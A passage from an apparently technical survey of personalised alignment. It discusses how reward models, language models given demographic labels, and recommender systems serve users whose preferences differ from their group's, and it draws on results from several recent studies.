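$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_u)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the description predicts the user's choices. The second penalises descriptions for departing from $p(z)$, a starting distribution that all users share. When there is little evidence about a user, their description therefore stays close to $p(z)$. For a new user, the system runs the encoder on their comparisons and needs no further training.

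One of the language tests resembles the case of a member who disagrees with their group. Two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four pets but ranked the middle two in opposite orders. On the disputed comparisons, a single reward model was right 63% of the time, while VPL was right 100% of the time. The gains were smaller on chatbot answers. VPL raised accuracy from 50% to 75% with two kinds of user, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, but only from 53% to 61% with four kinds.

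In these tests, every new user had the same tastes as some user in the training data. The encoder only had to identify which known kind of user each one was, and its descriptions of users clustered by kind. This is close to assigning people to hidden groups, and the tests don't show what happens to someone whose tastes match no user in the training data.

Later work suggests that VPL may predict poorly for people unlike those it was trained on. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that its own methods predicted the choices of such users, who were simulated, better than VPL did. In two of the paper's environments, VPL's encoder failed numerically and produced no usable description of the user.

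*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) documents a harder-to-notice failure called posterior collapse, in which the reward model stops using $z$. The test for it reverses every choice in a user's record, creating an imaginary user with opposite tastes, and runs the encoder on both records. In a collapsed model, the encoder gives both users the same description. A dissenter could then make any number of contrary choices without changing the system's answers.

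### What a mix of shared preferences can express

Mukherjee and colleagues gave each group its own weights on a set of shared traits. Reward factorisation does this for each person. User $u$'s reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where each $\phi_k$ is a reward function common to all users, perhaps one for conciseness and one for formality.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of how certain those weights are. Its encoder turns each of a user's comparisons into a normal distribution over the user's position in a space of preferences. It then combines these distributions, giving more weight to the precise ones. Each shared reward function also has a position in the space, and the functions nearest the user get the largest weights. The method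 pulls users with short records towards a mixture centred on the $K$ shared functions, so the group has several centres, whereas VPL pulls these users towards a single starting distribution.

| Accuracy for users left out of training | PRISM | Simulated users with very diverse tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 60.2% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 58.8% | 86.9% |
| Uncertainty-aware factorisation | 61.6% | 95.1% |

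These new users come from the same population as the training users, so the table doesn't show what happens to someone quite different, but we can work it out from the method's structure. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the gap between a user's scores for any two responses is a weighted average of the gaps in the shared functions. If all $K$ functions score gentle feedback above blunt, so will every user's personal reward, however many times the user chooses blunt. Ordinary shrinkage would adapt to those choices, though slowly.

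Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial users who had opposite tastes. With one shared function and no negative weights, predictions were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Accuracy rose to 89% when they either allowed negative weights or kept the weights non-negative and added a second shared function. A model with non-negative weights can represent both sides of a disagreement if it learns a function for each, but it may not learn one for a rare preference on a narrow matter. Negative weights help only if some function isolates that matter. If a function mixes bluntness with length, for example, reversing it reverses both.

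Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from personal corrections in PRISM and Community Alignment. Their model allowed negative weights, so a restriction to non-negative weights cannot explain the result. Excessive shrinkage cannot explain it either, because when they varied the penalty that shrinks each correction towards zero on Community Alignment, removing it made no measurable difference.

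### Users whom training leaves behind

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use meta reward modelling to keep training from neglecting users who are hard to predict. The method learns starting weights $w_0$ from which one small adjustment, based on a user's own comparisons, works well:

$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_u(w_0)$$

$L_u$ is the loss on those comparisons. The starting weights play the part of the group's average, and the step size $\alpha$ controls how far the user's record can move the estimate. During training, the method tests each adjusted model on the user's remaining comparisons and gives more weight to users for whom it still predicts badly. For new PRISM users, accuracy was as follows:

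| Version | All users | Worst 50% | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 53.2% | 43.9% | 37.9% |
| No extra weight for hard users | 64.5% | 52.7% | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| No learned starting point | 63.1% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 36.1% |

The extra weight helped everyone slightly, including typical users. But many users in the worst-scoring tenth may not be unusual, because chance alone could produce low scores. If each user had eleven test comparisons, half the PRISM median, and the system predicted everybody equally well, the lowest-scoring tenth would still score only about 39%. Cai and colleagues also report better results for the worst-served annotators in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Chance affects those results much less because each annotator labelled thousands of pairs, but a tenth of the 40 annotators is only four people.

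Favouring the worst-served users risks fitting noise, as maximin over individuals does. This may be why concentrating on the hardest tenth of users in each training batch worked worse than concentrating on the hardest half, even for the hardest users.

An accurate reward model does not guarantee good service either. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained simulated robots for scripted users who wanted particular speeds, heights or levels of energy use. Each user's reward model was at least 90% accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet reinforcement learning often failed to find behaviour the model scored highly, especially when that behaviour was far from what the untrained robot did. For a user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, however long training ran.

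Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, uses other people's preferences as stepping stones. It trains a policy for one user, saves it and checks how well each saved policy would suit everyone else. It then picks the worst-served user whom some saved policy already suits reasonably well, and continues training from that policy. A robot that has learned to run at speed 4 for one person is a better starting point for speed 5 than an untrained robot. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest. With 100 users and error-free feedback, satisfaction was:

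| Robot and preference | Average, standard training | Average, CurriPO | Worst user, standard training | Worst user, CurriPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed | 0.352 | 0.512 | 0.001 | 0.235 |
| HalfCheetah, speed and energy | 0.227 | 0.319 | 0.018 | 0.155 |
| Hopper, speed | 0.309 | 0.415 | 0.008 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.142 | 0.280 | 0.011 | 0.077 |

The worst-served users gained most in proportion, though on the Hopper robot they were still served badly. A person whose preferences are unlike any other user's would probably gain less, because CurriPO does not train for a user until some saved policy passes a minimum score for them. Language models could have a similar problem. If the reference model almost never writes blunt feedback, training will rarely produce any to reward, even if the dissenter's taste for it is modelled perfectly.

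### When a personal model does worse than a shared one

Shrinkage can keep a dissenter's estimate too close to the group's, so a designer might instead train a reward model on each person's data alone. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) tested this approach on five writing tasks. A language model produced up to 30 drafts, a reward model picked one, and the researchers measured how closely the wording of that draft matched what the user had written.

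On product reviews, personal reward models picked worse drafts than a shared one, although their scores correlated slightly better on average with the drafts' true quality (0.43 against 0.40). For 25% of users, but none under the shared model, the personal model gave nearly the same score to every draft, so it was useless for choosing between them. The study used the 20 people with the longest histories, so a long history did not prevent the problem.

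On titles for academic papers, the personal models had a higher correlation than the shared model, 0.37 against 0.24, and the shared model picked no better than chance. Zhang and He improved the personal models by having them also predict how uncertain each score was, so that training gave less weight to examples they could not predict. On every task, these models picked better drafts when they had more to choose from. With 30 drafts, they closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between random and perfect selection.

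Two studies by Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest when each approach works better. Each study used small neural networks trained on 30 labelled examples per person, either separately for each person or on everyone's labels together. In the first, 21 people judged whether a character in a farming game behaved respectfully. They often disagreed, and the personal networks scored 59% while the pooled network scored 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, nine people judged dilemmas for driverless cars and agreed more often. Given a numerical summary of each dilemma, the personal networks scored 79% and the pooled network 77%. Given images, which are harder to learn from, the personal networks fell to 67% and the pooled network stayed at 77%. This pattern fits the shrinkage formula, under which pooling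 helps more when people differ less and when each person's data is less informative.

For chatbots, the evidence for personal models is still modest. On new PRISM users, Lee and colleagues report a gain of 1.4 percentage points over one shared reward model, and Cai and colleagues report a gain of 0.7. Some of each gain may come from a better shared component, since both studies compared whole methods. Eldagla and colleagues tested personalization more directly by scoring each user's choices with another user's personal model, and accuracy barely changed on PRISM and Community Alignment.

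Another benchmark suggests that personal models are of little use when they have very little data. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs answers that meet a user's specific needs with answers that ignore them. The best general model, which had no information about the user, picked the answer that met the user's needs 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. The best of the models fine-tuned for personalisation did so 60% to 68% of the time. But the data contained only one question per user, and the general model was a much stronger language model. Human raters also rated the answers that ignored the user's needs somewhat lower for general quality, so a model could sometimes choose correctly without knowing anything about the user.

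*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves a condition under which learning from many users at once works well. It assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared traits that the system must discover, and that each user's best response beats the alternatives by a fixed margin. The users' weights must together cover every direction in the space of traits that could change someone's best response. A simple learner's total error then stays bounded, however long it runs. Without this coverage, total error keeps growing for every learner in a broad class, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

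If nobody in the training data cares about humour, their choices don't show which responses are funny, and the system is unprepared for a later user who does care. A few dissenters can provide that information, so a developer who removes unusual users as outliers may also remove the information needed to serve the next unusual user.

### Asking the user

A system can often avoid much of this estimation by asking. In the feedback example, gentle feedback suits 80% of users. If the system asks each user whether they want blunt feedback, and they answer reliably, every later response can suit them. This adds an average of 0.2 suitable responses each time the system gives feedback. Suppose that answering the question is as much trouble as receiving $c$ unsuitable responses. Asking is worthwhile if the system will give feedback $m$ times and $0.2m > c$. If the question is as annoying as one unsuitable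 response, the system would need to give feedback at least six times for asking to be worthwhile. If only 1% of users wanted blunt feedback, it would need to do so more than a hundred times.

Unreliable answers make a single question less valuable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time, which is the rate we would expect if each choice independently had a 20% chance of being a slip. With that error rate, a user who picks blunt feedback once is equally likely to be a dissenter or a typical member who slipped, so one question does not improve the system's choice. Asking again only when the first answer is "blunt", and switching only if the user repeats it, raises the share of users with suitable feedback from 80% to 89.6%. This takes 1.32 questions per person on average. A plain question about bluntness is probably more reliable than a choice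 between two drafts, and if its error rate were 5%, one question would raise that share to 95%.

When there are many things it could ask about, the system also has to choose its questions. Poddar and colleagues chose the comparisons that would reveal the most about a user's description $z$, and in simulated control tasks this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns from complete preference profiles how people's preferences correlate, then uses each answer to update its predictions about all the preferences it hasn't asked about.

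This saves questions for most people, but it can miss a dissenting member. If people who want short answers usually want blunt feedback too, a user who asks for short answers may get blunt feedback without being asked about it. A system that looks for the most informative question overall may also wait until last to ask about a preference unrelated to the others, because the answer reveals little about the rest of the user's profile. A better rule for dissenters would choose the question whose answer is most likely to improve what the user gets.

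People work out some preferences only when they meet a new case, so they can't report them beforehand. Blair and colleagues therefore had a language model lead users through a conversation. Each user commented on a few examples of an agent's behaviour, and the model suggested which features seemed to matter to them and which others they might consider. The user replied, then judged an example about which the model was uncertain. The whole conversation became the instructions for a personal reward model. Accuracy was 68% in the farming study and 65% in the driving study, compared with 59% and 53% for a version that collected comments without this reflection.

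The conversations took 16 and 18 minutes on average, which is a long time to spend on a single value such as respect. In the driving study, plain labelling was also more efficient. Participants labelled 50 dilemmas in about 12 minutes, and 30 labels were enough for the personal networks to reach 79%. In the farming study, the conversation did better than 30 labels, so it seems most useful when people disagree and have trouble expressing their standard in a few examples. The language model was GPT-3.5, and newer models might learn more from the same conversation.

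Asking people about their preferences can also change their answers. Several participants revised their idea of respect after seeing features that the model had suggested. Some said this was helpful, but if a system mostly suggests what typical users care about, a dissenter could drift towards the group's view during the conversation meant to record how they differ.

The burden of asking also depends on who has to answer. Suppose the system watches each user's first choice, which fails to match the user's actual preference 20% of the time, and asks a question only if that choice differs from the group's usual one. It questions 32 of the 100 users, made up of 16 of the 20 dissenters and 16 of the other 80. Dissenters are therefore four times as likely to be asked, and someone who differs from the group on several matters may be asked about each. Four dissenters are never asked because their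 first choice happened to match the group's.

Asking everybody at the start takes 100 questions instead of 32, but it shares the work equally and reaches those four. It makes most sense when the group is known to be divided on a matter. When almost everyone agrees, questioning the whole group would waste a lot of time, and a setting that users can change at any time requires no effort from the majority. The few who need the setting still have to find it, so the system could mention it the first time someone chooses differently from the group, and save their answer permanently.

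## Telling a language model which group the user belongs to

Asking people what they want takes effort, so developers often give the language model an identity label instead. This is a statement of the user's demographic or social group, such as "the user is a 45-year-old woman with a degree", meant as a guide to what the user wants. It requires no clustering or preference data because the model has already learned from its training text to associate such groups with opinions and tastes. Sometimes the model is given no label and infers the user's group from a name, a dialect or earlier messages.

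### A centre made of words

If the prompt contains only a question and a label, the model's answer can depend on nothing else about the user. Two people with the same label who ask the same question get answers from the same distribution, just as two members of a cluster would. The label therefore works as a group centre. But a K-means centre is an average of recorded preferences, while this one comes from what people have written about the group, so it can be wrong about the group as well as about the member. If $c$ is the real average of the group's $n$ members and $\hat c$ is the model's idea of it, the average squared error is

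$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \hat c)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - c)^2}_{\text{within-group variance}} + \underbrace{(c - \hat c)^2}_{\text{error about the group}}$$

A model that exaggerates a group's preferences can suit the group's typical members better than one that uses the accurate average, while suiting dissenters worse. In the feedback example, 80 users want a bluntness of 0 and 20 want 10, so the real average is 2 and the within-group variance is 16. Suppose the model exaggerates the group's liking for gentleness and puts the centre at 0. The squared error for each of the 80 falls from 4 to 0, but for each of the 20 dissenters it rises from 64 to 100, which raises the average squared error from 16 to 20.

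When the prompt also includes the user's own words or history, the model combines them with the label using an implicit weight, whereas shrinkage uses an explicit weight that a developer can set. The only way to find out how much the label counts is to compare the model's answers with and without it.

### The ecological fallacy

Inferring a person's view from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. The inference is tempting because group averages often do differ. Suppose people rate how offensive comments are from 0 to 1, and one group's average rating is 0.05 higher than the overall average. Ratings within the group have a standard deviation of 0.25. A large enough survey would detect the difference between the averages, but predicting a member's rating from the group's average instead of the overall one reduces the expected squared error only from 0.065 to 0.0625, about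 4%.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether knowing annotators' demographics helps a model predict their individual labels. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. A second version added a layer shared by all members of each demographic group. A third had the same extra layers but assigned people to groups at random, to check whether any gain came from the demographics or just from the larger model.

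The scores below are macro F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that counts toxic and non-toxic labels equally.

| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

Telling the model annotators' real groups never worked significantly better than telling it no groups or shuffled ones, and the same was true for education and sexual orientation. The shuffled groups were a useful check on the result for the youngest annotators. Their score rose by a point with real groups, but it rose just as much with shuffled ones, so the gain can't be credited to knowing their age.

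The model already had about 17 training labels per annotator on average, so demographics added nothing detectable to a short personal record. They might still help when there is no record. The study also used a small language model, considered one attribute at a time and relied on a broad idea of toxicity. Orlikowski and colleagues expect an annotator's group to matter more for comments that attack that group.

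### What a profile adds

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, studied the case with no personal record. They asked seven language models to answer 55 World Values Survey questions on behalf of each of 1,000 respondents. The models received either no information about the respondent or a profile listing age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. They then compared the models' answers with the respondent's own.

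Accuracy here is the correlation across the 55 questions between the model's answers and the person's, averaged over all 1,000 people. The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom

$$\lVert m_u - c_g \rVert < \lVert x_u - c_g \rVert$$

where $m_u$ is the list of answers the model gave for person $u$, $x_u$ is the person's own list and $c_g$ is the centre of their demographic group, made up of the median answer to each question. In other words, it counts how often the model makes someone look more typical of their group than they are. If we replaced the model's answers with those of another random member of the group, the rate would be about 50%.

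| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Homogenisation rate, profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, and all five had homogenisation rates above 50%. A model could get a high rate by giving everyone middling answers, so Zhong and colleagues ran a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels among the 1,000 people, recalculated the rate, and repeated this 10,000 times for each model and each attribute. Shuffled groups all have roughly the same centre, so middling answers would score about as well with shuffled labels as with real ones. For the five models that improved,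 the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones on all six attributes, so their answers were moving towards the centre of the person's own group in particular.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gain in accuracy came from stereotyping and not from modelling individuals. It could hardly have come from anything else, because the profile contained only group memberships. Even the best possible guesser, given only the profile, would give all similar people the same central answers and so have a homogenisation rate close to 100%. A high rate therefore shows that a profile is not enough to predict how someone differs from people like them, but it does not prove that a model is working badly.

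Judging by the accuracy figures, a profile seems to reveal little about how a person will answer. The five models that improved with profiles started between 0.336 and 0.584 and ended between 0.605 and 0.617. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.599 without a profile by giving everybody the same answers. With six facts about each person, the best model was therefore only 0.018 more accurate than a good guess at what people in general would say.

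But some of the models' errors were avoidable. Five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, QwQ-32B by 77%. In six, answers varied less within groups than real people's answers did. The profile moved Qwen2.5-7B's answers towards group centres but made them less accurate, so a model can stereotype without gaining the average accuracy that might justify it. The larger model homogenised more than the smaller one in both the Llama and Qwen families, but two families are too few to establish a rule.

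### Less typical is not more accurate

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation of up to five turns in which the user asked for career or investment advice and mentioned the same facts in passing. The homogenisation rate fell in every model, from 66% to 44% on average. They recommend that systems build a history of interactions instead of storing demographic labels.

That advice is sensible, but this result is weak support for it, because an answer further from the group's centre doesn't help a dissenting member if it is in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 moved furthest from the group centres, with rates falling to 32% and 40%, and both became less accurate than they had been with no information about the user. GPT-5.1 scored 0.539 after career conversations and 0.574 after investment ones, compared with 0.584 with no information.

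The conversations may have given the models little useful information, because another language model wrote them from the same demographic profiles. Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM, and the answers from three of four models again moved away from the group centres. But this check measured only the distance from those centres, so it cannot show whether the answers came closer to what the 80 users believed.

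Personal information does not always lower the homogenisation rate. When Zhong and colleagues kept the profile and added statements from the person's own survey answers, such as that the user is sceptical of government, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 81% to 93%. They suspect that the model treated the statements as further clues to the person's group. That would harm dissenters, because the model would treat even their most personal remarks as evidence that they are typical of their group. But the figure doesn't show whether accuracy also rose, and the researchers ran this test on only one model.

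### When the model is wrong about the group

How accurately a model predicts a group's typical view from its label is separate from how far a member is from that view. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this accuracy in 23 open-weight models, using 43,402 judgments by 971 annotators of how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were. For each text, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the five points of the rating scale with how a group's annotators had rated the text, first without a label and then with one.

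They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance that Jo used. On a five-point scale it is

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \Big| \sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j \Big|$$

In one example, four men and four women rated the same comment on a five-point scale. The men split evenly between the second and third points. Two of the women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same mean, but the distance between them is $0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1$, so each rating would have to move one step on average to make the two groups' ratings match. The researchers convert this distance to a similarity score by dividing it by 4, the largest possible distance, and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.75.

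Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a member of a particular group barely changed how well they matched people's ratings, averaged over all groups. But the match improved for White annotators and for men, and worsened for women and for Asian and Black annotators. The drop was largest for Black annotators: 0.033, and 0.074 on offensiveness alone.

This is partly because the labels moved ratings by the wrong amount. The table compares how far each label shifted the ratings of instruction-tuned models with how far the group's ratings actually differed from the average annotator's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

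| Task and group | Real difference | Shift caused by label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, White annotators | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Black annotators | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators, produced one for women where there was almost none, and got the direction wrong for Asian annotators' views of politeness. Overshooting the real difference by 0.028 is a smaller error than missing all 0.052 of it, as a model would without the label, so the overshoot alone would not worsen the match. The match probably worsened because the models' ratings of offensiveness were already too high or had the wrong spread. Across models and profiles, the more a label raised those ratings, the worse the match became.

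These findings concern groups, so they bear only indirectly on individual dissenters. Occhipinti and colleagues say they do not treat demographic categories as proxies for individual perspectives. But exaggerating a group's centre adds to the distance a dissenter already has from the group. A Black annotator whose views of offensiveness match the overall average is 0.052 away from the group's real centre, and the label moves the model's rating by 0.080.

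Labels may not correct a reward model's bias either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with survey answers from 60 demographic groups and found that the models consistently favoured some groups' opinions over others'. Prompting the models to adopt a group's perspective was not enough to overcome this. If the reward model used in training keeps favouring the same views, there is more bias for a label in the chatbot's prompt to correct.

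### The same identity, cued in different ways

A model's answers depend on how it learns who the user is, so it does not have one fixed idea of each group. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same user identities in six ways, including a name, a direct statement and an earlier conversation. They asked for advice and judgments that mostly should not depend on age, gender or race, such as whether the user was to blame in a dispute. Eight sets of questions and three attributes gave each cue 24 chances to produce significant differences between groups.

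A name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) produced such a difference in 1 of the 24 cases, a real person's earlier conversation in 9, and a direct statement of the group in the user's own message in 20. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat an explicit mention as a request to tailor the answer. Sometimes it is, but people also mention their age or gender in passing, and those who disagree with their group may then get an answer more typical of it without wanting one.

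Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, legal and salary advice. They recorded how each cue changed a model's answer to each prompt, then correlated these changes. The changes depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signalled. The correlation was 0.98 between cues of the same type that signalled different races, and 0.66 between cues of different types that signalled the same race. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues made answers more favourable to Black users than to White ones, and others did the opposite.

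These studies weaken the comparison between a label and a measured centre. A cluster's average doesn't depend on how a member writes, but a language model's centre for a group differs somewhat depending on whether the user says "I am a Black man", gives the name Tyrone or writes in African American English. A developer who tests only with names could conclude that a chatbot ignores identity and miss how it responds when users describe themselves.

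### Groups with too little variety

A model could still serve dissenters in a limited way if its answers for a group varied as much as the group's members do. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 American participants with those of four models from 2023. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability, and collected 100 free-text answers per identity and question from each source.

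The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When asked what it is like to be non-binary in America, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Some non-binary participants said the matter was more complicated for them, and one used both "he" and "they".

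Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not supply the missing points of view. At a temperature high enough for GPT-4 to use as many unusual words and phrases as people did, its sentences no longer made sense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on the other three measures.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because a model that perfectly minimised the usual training loss would reproduce all the variety in its training data. Later fine-tuning probably contributes, given the evidence on instruction tuning and divided opinion. The training text may also contribute, because the people who mention a group are often outsiders. In the same study, the models' answers on behalf of non-binary people and people with impaired vision were often closer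 to other participants' imitations of those groups than to the groups' own answers. For example, GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

Models can also portray members of some groups as more alike than members of others, a pattern known as homogeneity bias. For *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 very short texts, including stories and biographies, about Americans of four ethnic groups. They converted each text to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. The differences for Asian and Hispanic Americans were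 0.31 and 0.18. The difference between texts about women and men was only 0.04.

If the same bias affects advice and recommendations, minority users who differ from their group would find it harder to get an answer that fits them than White users who differ just as much from theirs. Neither study tested this. Both studies used models from 2023, so their figures are better evidence that the problem is worth checking for than of how large it is in current systems.

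### When the label contradicts what the user has said

A user who disagrees with their group can often solve the problem by stating their preference, provided the model gives that statement more weight than the group label. Liu and colleagues tested whether models do this in 2024. They gave seven models a persona with an identity and an explicit opinion, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending, and asked for statements that this person would make. They called a persona incongruous if belonging to the group made the opinion less likely. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement expressed the opinion in the prompt.

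| Topic | Opinion alone | Opinion typical of the stated group | Opinion unusual for the stated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The same opinions appear in all three columns, so the first column makes this an unusually clear test of a label's effect. On politics, naming the group helped typical members by less than one point and hurt dissenters by nearly 16. Even if the small gain is real, adding the label would raise the average only if fewer than about 5% of users held the unusual opinion. The errors were often stereotypes. When the models were told that a person held an unusual view, they sometimes wrote in support of the usual one.

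The models in this test included GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2, and newer models may do better. GPT-3.5, which followed instructions best, already showed almost no gap on race and none on gender, though on politics it fell from 100% to 83.5%. The size of the gap in current models is an open question, but a developer could measure it in a particular system by running the same three conditions.

More recent evidence covers preferences that users show without stating them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) gave language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lists of 25 films or songs a user had liked and asked for recommendations. They then repeated the request with one sentence added, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." The added sentence was true and contained no instruction to use it.

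Rewording a prompt also changes a model's recommendations, so Gan and Dong compared the effect of the identity sentence with that of three paraphrases that mentioned no identity. On a scale where 0 means identical lists and higher numbers mean greater change, the paraphrases scored between 0.45 and 0.61, depending on the model and dataset, and the identity sentence scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher. Most of the change seen with the identity sentence therefore came from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

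The added change had a consistent direction, which matters more here. Gan and Dong scored each item by how much more popular it was in the user's demographic group than among all users, and compared the average score of the two lists:

$$\text{shift} = \text{average excess popularity with the label} - \text{average without it}$$

The shift was positive for all three models on both datasets, between 0.055 and 0.068 on a popularity scale from 0 to 1. Even with 25 examples of a person's taste, the models gave some weight to what other people of the same age or gender liked. For a user whose history is unusual for the group, this replaces some good evidence about their taste with worse evidence.

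Gan and Dong reduce the shift by reordering the recommendations afterwards. Their method moves items down if they are especially popular in the user's group, and moves them further for users whose history is less typical of it. This cut the average shift by 62%. The share of lists with at least one item the user later liked rose from 84% to 88%, while a measure that gives more credit for placing such items near the top fell slightly. A developer who has a user's history could also leave out the identity sentence, which would prevent the shift without reordering.

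### When a label is worth having

Group labels help most when a system has little other information about the user. In Zhong and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-70B gave the weakest answers without a profile and improved the most with one, by 0.269. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can be a useful starting estimate, even though it added nothing once their model had learned from each person's own annotations. Occhipinti and colleagues compared groups by gender, race and education, and found that group labels moved base models, which have had no instruction tuning, closer to every group's real ratings.

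However, a label can improve a model's ratings even if the model doesn't capture how the group differs from other people. Without labels, the models in that last study rated workplace emails as much less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 against 0.58. Most labels raised the ratings, bringing them closer to people's, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved them in the direction that the group actually differed from other people. A general correction for underrating politeness would have helped without mentioning anyone's identity.

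Other labels are useful because they state a fact that changes the right answer. Tonneau and colleagues included the user's location in their legal questions because American states have different laws on matters such as overtime pay. A New Hampshire worker who disagrees with all their neighbours still needs to know New Hampshire law. Some labels can be both a relevant fact and evidence of what the user prefers. A user's age can affect the right dose of a medicine, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they want the explanation kept simple.

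## What recommender systems show about users with unusual tastes

Recommender systems have matched people by taste since the 1990s, so researchers have had time to measure what happens to users who fit no group well. Most of the evidence comes from films and music, where a system may have records of hundreds of choices by one person.

The usual method is collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked. A simple version finds a user's neighbours, the people whose past ratings most resemble theirs, and predicts the user's rating of a new item as a weighted average:

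$$\hat r_{ui} = \frac{\sum_{v} s_{uv}\, r_{vi}}{\sum_{v} s_{uv}}$$

Here $r_{vi}$ is neighbour $v$'s rating of item $i$, and $s_{uv}$ is the similarity between the past ratings of $u$ and $v$. The method needs no information about the item itself. Content-based methods instead learn from descriptions of the items that one person liked, without using data from anyone else.

### Grey sheep

Collaborative filtering works poorly for grey sheep, users who neither agree nor disagree consistently with any group. The system could easily predict the ratings of someone who always disagreed with a group by reversing the group's ratings. But a grey sheep's similarity to every other user is close to zero, so other people's ratings are a poor guide even when reversed.

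In *Fulfilling the Needs of Gray-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems, A Clustering Solution*, Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett cluster users with a version of K-means and calculate how well each user's ratings correlate with the nearest cluster centre. They classify anyone below a cut-off as a grey sheep, meaning a user with unusual tastes. Grey sheep get recommendations from a content-based model trained on their own ratings and on information about each film, such as its genre, director and reviews, while other users get collaborative filtering.

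The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, which run from 1 to 5 on MovieLens and from 1 to 10 on FilmTrust.

| Data | Grey sheep | Error for all users | Error for grey sheep, collaborative | Error for grey sheep, content-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 18 of 943 | 0.774 | 0.791 | 0.748 |
| FilmTrust | 157 of 1,214 | 1.480 | 1.615 | 1.431 |

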